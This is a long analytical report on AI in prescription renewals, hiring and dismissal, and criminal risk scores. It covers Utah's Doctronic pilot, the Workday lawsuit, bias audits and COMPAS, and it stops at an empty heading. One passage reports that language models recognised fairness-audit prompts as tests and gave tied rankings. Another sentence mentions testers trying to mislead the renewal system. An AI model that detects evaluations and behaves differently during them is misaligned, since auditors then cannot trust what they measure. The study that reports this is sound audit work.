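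A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks whether the drug still works, whether she has side effects or allergies, what else she takes and whether she has had the necessary blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

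The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, leaving 190. Flecainide was one of the two heart-rhythm drugs in the 1991 trial in which more patients died on treatment than on placebo, so it was surprising to find it on a list meant for routine renewals.

Under the contract, a doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would check each renewal afterwards, and from then on doctors would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state has since tightened the first step by requiring a separate 250 renewals for each group of medications and the office's approval before the next phase.

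TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |

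If the first reviewing doctor was always right, 258 of these requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI escalated 193 of them, or about 75%. It recommended renewing the other 65, but the doctor wanted more information. If only the 3% of recommended renewals that neither of two doctors approved count as misses, the AI escalated about 90% of the requests that needed a doctor's attention. Either figure is more useful than the 91% for judging what would happen without the doctors, because requests the AI fails to escalate would go straight to the pharmacy.

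The planned sample of 250 renewals is also small. Even if it contained no errors, the true error rate across a whole group of drugs could be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three. The contract lists about 40 cardiovascular drugs. If they form one group, the sample would include about six renewals per drug on average, and six correct renewals of one drug are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Similar drugs may share many risks, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger, but blood-pressure tablets and cholesterol tablets require different checks.

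A doctor's agreement with the AI does not show how the patient fared either. According to TechTarget, the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's dizzy spells, the doctor could agree with the renewal and the patient could still fall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal some of what patients leave out.

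The contract's benchmarks include approval rates, agreement with doctors, successful transmission to pharmacies, requests for a human, customer satisfaction and speed. None of them measures patients' health, and unlike the eye-screening trial, the contract sets no threshold that the AI must meet. Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about. To find out whether the service helps, the state would have to compare its users with similar patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way, and count missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions in both groups.

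Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) dates the request to March, but the letter is dated 20 April. The board had discussed the pilot with officials at its March meeting, which may explain the discrepancy.

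The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said the pilot was already as safe as ordinary care because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and doctors were still approving every renewal. It added that only 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter, and that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The board later voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in support of stronger safeguards.

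The state's answer is convincing about the first phase, when a doctor can stop a bad renewal, but it does not address the board's objection that nobody reassesses the patient before she gets her tablets in the later phases. Still, the board's description of normal care is rather generous. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Where that is true, asking the patient questions about side effects could be an improvement. The state could measure how often this happens in Utah.

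Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The programme's first 12 months ended in late October 2026, and according to the state's answers to common questions, the office still had to decide whether to continue it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (4 November 2026) does not mention the programme ending.

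### The pilots of October 2026

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose pelvic floor problems in women and draft exercise plans. Physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its app can issue a patient's first prescription. The app scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels.

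Officials justified the expansion mainly by citing a shortage of doctors. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. Intermountain and University of Utah Health also signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings.

The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla's contract requires the AI to agree with reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment.

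The reliability of these standards depends on how many cases are checked. HealthDay reports that the first phase covers 100 patients, the second covers 400, and the sample after that is at least 10% each month. If the AI agreed with doctors on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as low as 89%. If only four of those patients had a condition that required a hard stop, catching all four would be weak evidence that the AI catches such conditions reliably. It is sensible to accept this uncertainty for acne cream, since the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but the same sample would be far too small for blood thinners.

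### What regulators allow

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate the people who practise medicine. Software that prescribes drugs fits neither system well.

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA added that it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A program that suggests a drug to a doctor and cites the relevant guideline could therefore avoid FDA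 review. IDx-DR does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images.

A chatbot that renews a prescription by itself does not seem to qualify for the exemption either, since no professional reviews its advice before it takes effect. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states, and they would not tell an Associated Press reporter whether they had asked the FDA for permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That is much weaker than an authorization, because no federal reviewer has examined the evidence and the agency could change its mind. Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law still requires a prescription for these drugs, which may be one reason every automatic renewal carries a licensed doctor's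 name.

California has chosen almost the opposite policy. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) gives the official summary of the bill, which became Chapter 854 of the Statutes of 2026 on 30 September. It forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" legally reserved for licensed professionals. When software informs a patient's care, these providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional can still exercise independent judgment. The rules exempt paperwork and messages that involve no professional judgment. Medical boards can act against doctors who break the rules, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop the unlicensed practice of a health profession.

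An earlier draft required reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The final version protects a doctor's ability to disagree but doesn't require her to use it, so a doctor who approves every recommendation in ten seconds might well comply. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position.

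A service like Doctronic's later phases would probably be illegal in a California clinic. Read literally, the ban might also cover autonomous eye screening, which has far better evidence behind it. A rule based on who makes a decision rather than how well they make it will sometimes exclude systems that have passed a good trial along with those that have not.

### Who is liable

When a doctor follows bad advice from software, the patient in the United States can usually sue her for negligence. The court will ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. The patient may also be able to sue the hospital for choosing or maintaining the software badly, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

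Liability is harder to assign when an AI system is more autonomous, because the doctor has less to do with the decision. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This is sensible because only the company, not the clinic, can improve the software.

Utah divides responsibility differently. A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription the AI renews, and the company, Doctronic, must have insurance that covers AI-related harm or set aside its own money for claims. Patients keep all their usual rights to sue. But the state's contract with Doctronic protects the named doctor from professional discipline for relying on the AI, as long as she does not deal directly with the patient. That clause is hard to reconcile with the state's public statement that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are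 "untouched". A doctor could therefore be sued over a renewal she never saw, even though her licensing authority has agreed not to discipline her for it.

According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the contract leaves Doctronic's own accountability for injuries unclear. A court would also have to decide what counts as negligence by a program, and whether to compare the program with a careful doctor or with other software.

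An injured patient would need evidence of what the AI asked and what she answered. Doctronic has promised to log every decision and make the logs available for review. But the contract exempts its AI from the state's telehealth requirement to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Other laws may still entitle her to that information, but she might have to go to court to get it.

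## Hiring, discipline and dismissal

Unlike a patient harmed by a wrongly renewed drug, a rejected job applicant usually cannot show that she was harmed, because nobody sees how well she would have done the job. This also makes it harder for employers to judge a hiring tool by its results than for a hospital to judge a screening program. The legal and professional standards are instead that the tool measures something the job requires and treats applicants equally.

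### Job-relatedness and equal treatment

An employer may be quite satisfied with screening software that makes many mistakes, because the mistakes mostly harm applicants. Suppose 400 people apply for one post and 40 of them could do it well. If the software wrongly rejects 30 of those 40, the employer still has ten good candidates and loses almost nothing, but 30 people lose their chance at the job for no good reason.

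People also disagree about what makes a good hire. The usual measure is a supervisor's rating, which can reflect favouritism. Since no outcome can show conclusively who was a good hire, the applicant's best protection is a requirement that the employer's criteria relate to the work.

In the United States this requirement goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better-paid jobs. These rules excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that the rules were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race, as when a résumé screener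 marks down Black-sounding names. A screener that marks down gaps in employment may have a disparate impact on people who have been ill.

Applicants seem to care about similar things. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, draws on a theory that applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it relates to the job, gives them a chance to show what they can do and treats everyone consistently.

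### Predictive validity

Psychologists measure how well a selection method works mainly by its predictive validity, which is the correlation *r* between applicants' scores and their later performance in the job. A correlation of 0 means that the score is useless, and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly. Suppose that scores and performance both follow bell curves and an employer hires the better-scoring half of its applicants. The share of hires who turn out better than the average applicant is then

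1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With a useless score, this share is 50%.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and Ones pooled studies that compared two ways of using information about applicants, such as test results and interview ratings. Either an expert considered everything and formed an overall judgment, or a fixed formula combined the information. The formulas predicted job performance with a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the experts, even though the experts knew the jobs and organizations. By the calculation above, about 65 of every 100 people hired by formula would be better than average, compared with 59 of those hired by experts.

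A likely reason is that people weigh the same fact differently from one applicant to the next. But people supply some of the numbers that go into such formulas, including interview ratings, so this is not evidence for replacing people altogether. It is not clearly evidence for language models either, because a model that reads a résumé and gives an overall impression works more like the expert than the formula, especially if its answer changes with the wording.

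Estimates of validity also suffer from the selective labels problem, since employers observe the performance only of people they hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of those hired will be close together, and the correlation between scores and performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by raising their estimates. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) argued that earlier reviews had raised them far too much. Many of the underlying studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had not chosen using that test, so there was little to correct. The table compares the paper's estimates with an influential set that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

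| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Better-than-average hires per 100, using the 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a set standard. Some researchers still defend the larger statistical corrections, which raise estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance. Even with those corrections, the best methods produce many mistakes, and a vendor that promises to identify the best candidates reliably claims much more than decades of research can support.

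A hiring tool with high validity can still treat applicants unequally. If supervisors underrate older workers, a tool can predict the supervisors' ratings more accurately by underrating older applicants too.

### Interviews by AI

Language models can now conduct a spoken interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardized test, then decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

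| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews therefore raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Retention rose because the firm hired more people, not because those hired were more likely to stay. Among people who started the job, about 82% in each group were still there a month later (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). This was still a good result for the firm, and better than most of its recruiters had predicted. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

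On average, the AI covered 6.8 of 14 possible topics and the recruiters covered 5.5, partly because recruiters ended more interviews early. This fits the older finding that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones.

Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by AI. Of those given a choice, 78% chose the AI, though they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. But 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to a machine, and another 7% because the system failed.

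The experiment is strong evidence that AI can collect information for a recruiter, but it did not test whether AI can choose whom to hire. It measured retention for only a month, in entry-level jobs with very high turnover. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he says voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

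Cheap interviews can also shift more of the burden of hiring onto applicants. In the experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. An employer that pays almost nothing for each interview can ask thousands of people to spend that time on a job they have little chance of getting, and it never learns how good the people who didn't complete the interview were.

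### Language models that screen résumés

Most research on bias in résumé screening copies a method that economists developed for testing employers. The researcher writes one résumé, puts different names on it and counts how often each version succeeds.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than identical applicants with typically Black names. This gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured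 men, while most later models favoured women.

A bias in the opposite direction does not compensate anyone, because an applicant whom one employer rejects for having a white-sounding name gains nothing from another employer's earlier prejudice against someone else. Employers who rely on an audit of last year's model may be wrong even about which group this year's model is biased against.

Newer models may have smaller biases of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications side by side. After correcting for the number of tests, the study found no statistically significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. Being listed first moved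 an applicant up about a tenth of a place in the rankings, at least as much as any racial effect measured on the same rankings.

They also found a weakness in the usual method of comparing applications that are identical except for the names. The models ranked four such applications equal every time, and nearly always identified the request as a test of fairness. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so these ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that differed in quality.

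But their prompts were short and the models had their reasoning switched off. Karvonen and Marks found clear gaps with more realistic prompts. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt and model it plans to use, with its own job advertisements.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) asked ten fairly small open models to choose between two applicants for the same job, varying graduation dates, which reveal age, as well as names. The largest biases were against older people. Applicants over 45 were between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen than those under 35, depending on the model. This bias was on average 3.6 points stronger after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a program that predicts text into a useful assistant. Post-training also made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched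 the job.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers commonly check for unequal results with the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening test, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may still be able to defend the test by showing that it predicts job performance, though applicants can respond that a less harmful test would work as well.

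The ratio does not account for sample size. If 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women pass, it is again 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.84 and the employer meets the standard. Yet 800 fewer women have passed, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing pass rates can also obscure a large gap in failure rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass, the ratio is a comfortable 0.92, but women are five times as likely as men to fail.

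An audit can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Imagine 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 50 | 70 | 120 of 200 |
| Women who pass | 70 | 50 | 120 of 200 |
| All who pass | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 of 400 |

The ratio of pass rates is exactly 1 for both sex and race, but Black women pass at only 71% of the rate of white women or Black men. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would miss this gap.

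Finally, the rule measures only how many people pass, not whether they are the right people. A tool that chose the best-qualified men but picked women at random could have a perfect ratio and still reject many women who deserved to pass.

### When many employers use the same tool

Being able to try another employer helps an applicant less when they all screen with the same software.

Suppose three employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all three. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, all three employers wrongly reject only about one of the same people. If the employers share one tool that treats each applicant the same way every time, they all reject the same 100 people. Both cases produce 300 wrongful rejections in total and a 10% error rate at each employer, so no employer could detect the difference by auditing its own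 decisions.

Different models can have a similar effect if their developers trained them in similar ways. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models would probably reject her. If each model had accepted or rejected applicants at random with equal odds, about 1% would have been excluded, and if all had agreed every time, about half. The real figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of this increase probably came from the models agreeing about who was better qualified, which is what employers want from them. But the models also excluded 20.1% of older applicants, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

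The profiles were artificial and each applicant faced only one rival, so the percentages do not describe a real labour market. The mechanism is still worrying, because a rejected applicant cannot tell whether ten employers independently found her unsuitable or all made the same mistake. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators should measure how closely different firms' biases are correlated, since no single firm can.

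### Legal demands on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, relies on evidence of testing. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test each tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The auditor calculates the ratios described above for sex, race and combinations of the two, which would reveal the problem in the last table. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require the auditor to examine age or disability or check whether the tool predicts performance.

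Compliance also appears to be poor. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that strongly influence the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same group.

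In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold a software company liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, says that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer in this case. She dismissed the claim that the company had discriminated intentionally.

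In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this step is low. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over disparate impact. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way, but the district court hearing Mobley's case rejected that reading in 2017.

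On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended lawsuit, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. One surviving claim is that the software uses gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but let people outside California sue under that state's law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the applicants had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California.

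No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The company denies it, and says that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. The strength of that last point should depend on how employers use the software. If nobody looks at the lowest-ranked applications, the software has in effect rejected those people. A ruling against Workday would matter most for tools that many employers share, because the company would have to pay for mistakes that only it can correct.

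In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Employers would have had to assess their tools, give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a person where feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to rewrite the law. The National Law Review still lists Colorado among the places that restrict automated employment decisions, but the 2024 duties may not apply as first written.

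The EU AI Act covers the most stages of employment. It classifies as high-risk most AI that filters applications, evaluates candidates, allocates tasks based on personal traits, monitors performance or influences promotion and dismissal. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained people to do this, keep records and tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties now start on 2 December 2027. The Act has banned most software that infers workers' emotions since February 2025.

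### Discipline and dismissal in California

A machine's mistake does more harm when an employer is firing a worker than when it is rejecting an applicant, because the worker may lose an income she depends on. The mistake is also easier to correct, because the employer has seen her work, and she, her colleagues and her supervisor can dispute the facts.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer cannot use its output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The systems covered include productivity scores and attendance trackers as well as language models.

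Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because she packs 40% fewer boxes than her colleagues. The law appears to let a reviewer corroborate this with the data the software used or with other evidence, such as her supervisor's evaluations. If he checks only the box counts, he will find them correct and confirm the dismissal. But her supervisor might tell him that she handles the heaviest goods, and if he knew this, he would have to treat the comparison as misleading.

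When the employer has relied primarily on the software, it must tell the worker so in writing at the time of the decision, confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone who can answer questions. The worker can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used. The packer can therefore find out that the decision depended on box counts, but only after she has lost her job.

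The law does not define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the loss of a job. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and prosecutors can seek larger sums in court. A union can waive the new protections in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

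SB 947 does not cover hiring. Its predecessor, SB 7, would have, and would also have required employers to give notice before using automated systems in a much wider range of decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), both houses of the legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to even the most innocuous tools. In California, applicants rejected by software can still sue for discrimination, as Mobley did, but SB 947 gives them no right to notice or a human check.

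## Bail, sentencing and judging

Criminal defendants have long had stronger protection than job applicants. A judge has to hear a defendant before deciding his case, and usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review. Even a very accurate court would owe him a hearing and reasons, because much of what a judge decides can't be checked against an outcome.

### Predicting and punishing

A bail decision depends mostly on predicting whether the defendant will return for his trial and whether he will commit a crime before then. If the judge releases him, both outcomes are known within months, so researchers can check part of her record, but they never learn what the defendants she detained would have done. A sentence also depends partly on the risk of another crime, but its severity should match what the offender deserves, which nobody can check against later events.

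The same fact can raise a defendant's risk score and also be a reason for a shorter sentence. Suppose an 18-year-old and a 45-year-old commit identical burglaries. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool will probably give the 18-year-old the higher score, and on average it will be right. Many judges would still give him the shorter sentence, because they blame young people less for acting on impulse. A court that used the score to measure how much punishment he deserved would be making a serious mistake, even if the score predicted reoffending accurately.

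A hearing helps a judge both predict what a defendant will do and decide what he deserves. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe two reasons for requiring one. Classical writers thought a judge was more likely to be right after hearing both sides, while modern lawyers mostly treat a hearing as something the court owes each party. A defendant may know that the file lists his brother's conviction as his own, and correcting that error improves the prediction. He is also entitled to argue about what he deserves, even if nothing he says changes a fact in the file. Suttle and Lillis cite an account of fair hearings in which the judge must rely only on material the parties could answer, and her reasons must address their arguments. Both requirements are hard to meet when the material includes a score with a secret formula.

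### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS is the best-known score of this kind. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it to help officials decide how closely to supervise offenders and what treatment to offer them. It combines a person's criminal record with a long questionnaire about matters such as work, friends and family to produce a risk score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 is medium risk and 8 to 10 is high. The formula is secret, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports these attempts and found only one clear case of advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. Most court tools rely on statistical methods as old as those in COMPAS.

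In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also objected that the score described a group of similar people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could verify his questionnaire answers and his record, and it accepted that counting sex made the predictions more accurate. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence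 without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

But the Wisconsin court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the score must carry a warning that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk of minority offenders.

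These limits are weaker than they look. The court still allows a judge to consider the score when she decides whether an offender can live safely in the community, which is nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison him. A judge who has seen a high score can also write down independent reasons without knowing how much the score influenced her. And by checking the inputs, Loomis could correct a wrong answer, but he could not argue that the formula gave a correct answer too much weight.

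### ProPublica and the vendor's reply

Two months before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). It compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. In the table, as in ProPublica's analysis, a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending.

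| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those rated medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

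Northpointe replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016), using the same data. The company emphasized the last row of the table, which shows that roughly the same share of people rated medium or high reoffended in both groups, so a judge could read the score the same way whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe argued that the false positive rates differed because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending.

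Both sides had calculated correctly, but the rows they chose answer different people's questions. A judge sees a defendant's score without knowing what he will do, so she needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who would never have reoffended wants to know how likely the tool is to label him dangerous anyway.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that no tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe in these circumstances. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. Then

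FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will reoffend, and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

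Suppose the tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, it flags those in Group A at more than twice the rate of those in Group B. A useful tool could equalize all three rates only if both groups had the same overall reoffending rate or its predictions were perfect.

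A court could lower the rate in Group A by requiring a higher score before flagging anyone in that group. It would then release some people from Group A while detaining people from Group B with the same estimated risk. If the groups are races, the court would also be applying different rules to people because of their race, which the law usually forbids.

The result applies to people as much as to software. A judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe faces the same conflict, so it would remain if courts abolished COMPAS. It would also be harder to see, because few judges record their predictions.

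However, the formula does not prove that COMPAS is fair. It takes the base rates as given, and the Broward figures count new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and the tool's apparent success in predicting those arrests does not show that it is fair. The formula also doesn't settle which measure a court should equalize. That depends partly on how the court uses the tool, since unequal false positive rates matter much less when a flag leads to a reminder about a court date than when it leads to jail.

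Most later research has used Northpointe's standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which found that the tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the studies found that they predicted less well for defendants of colour. The studies mostly compared how often people of different races with the same score reoffended, so they could all be right and still leave ProPublica's complaint unanswered.

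### How accurate the scores are

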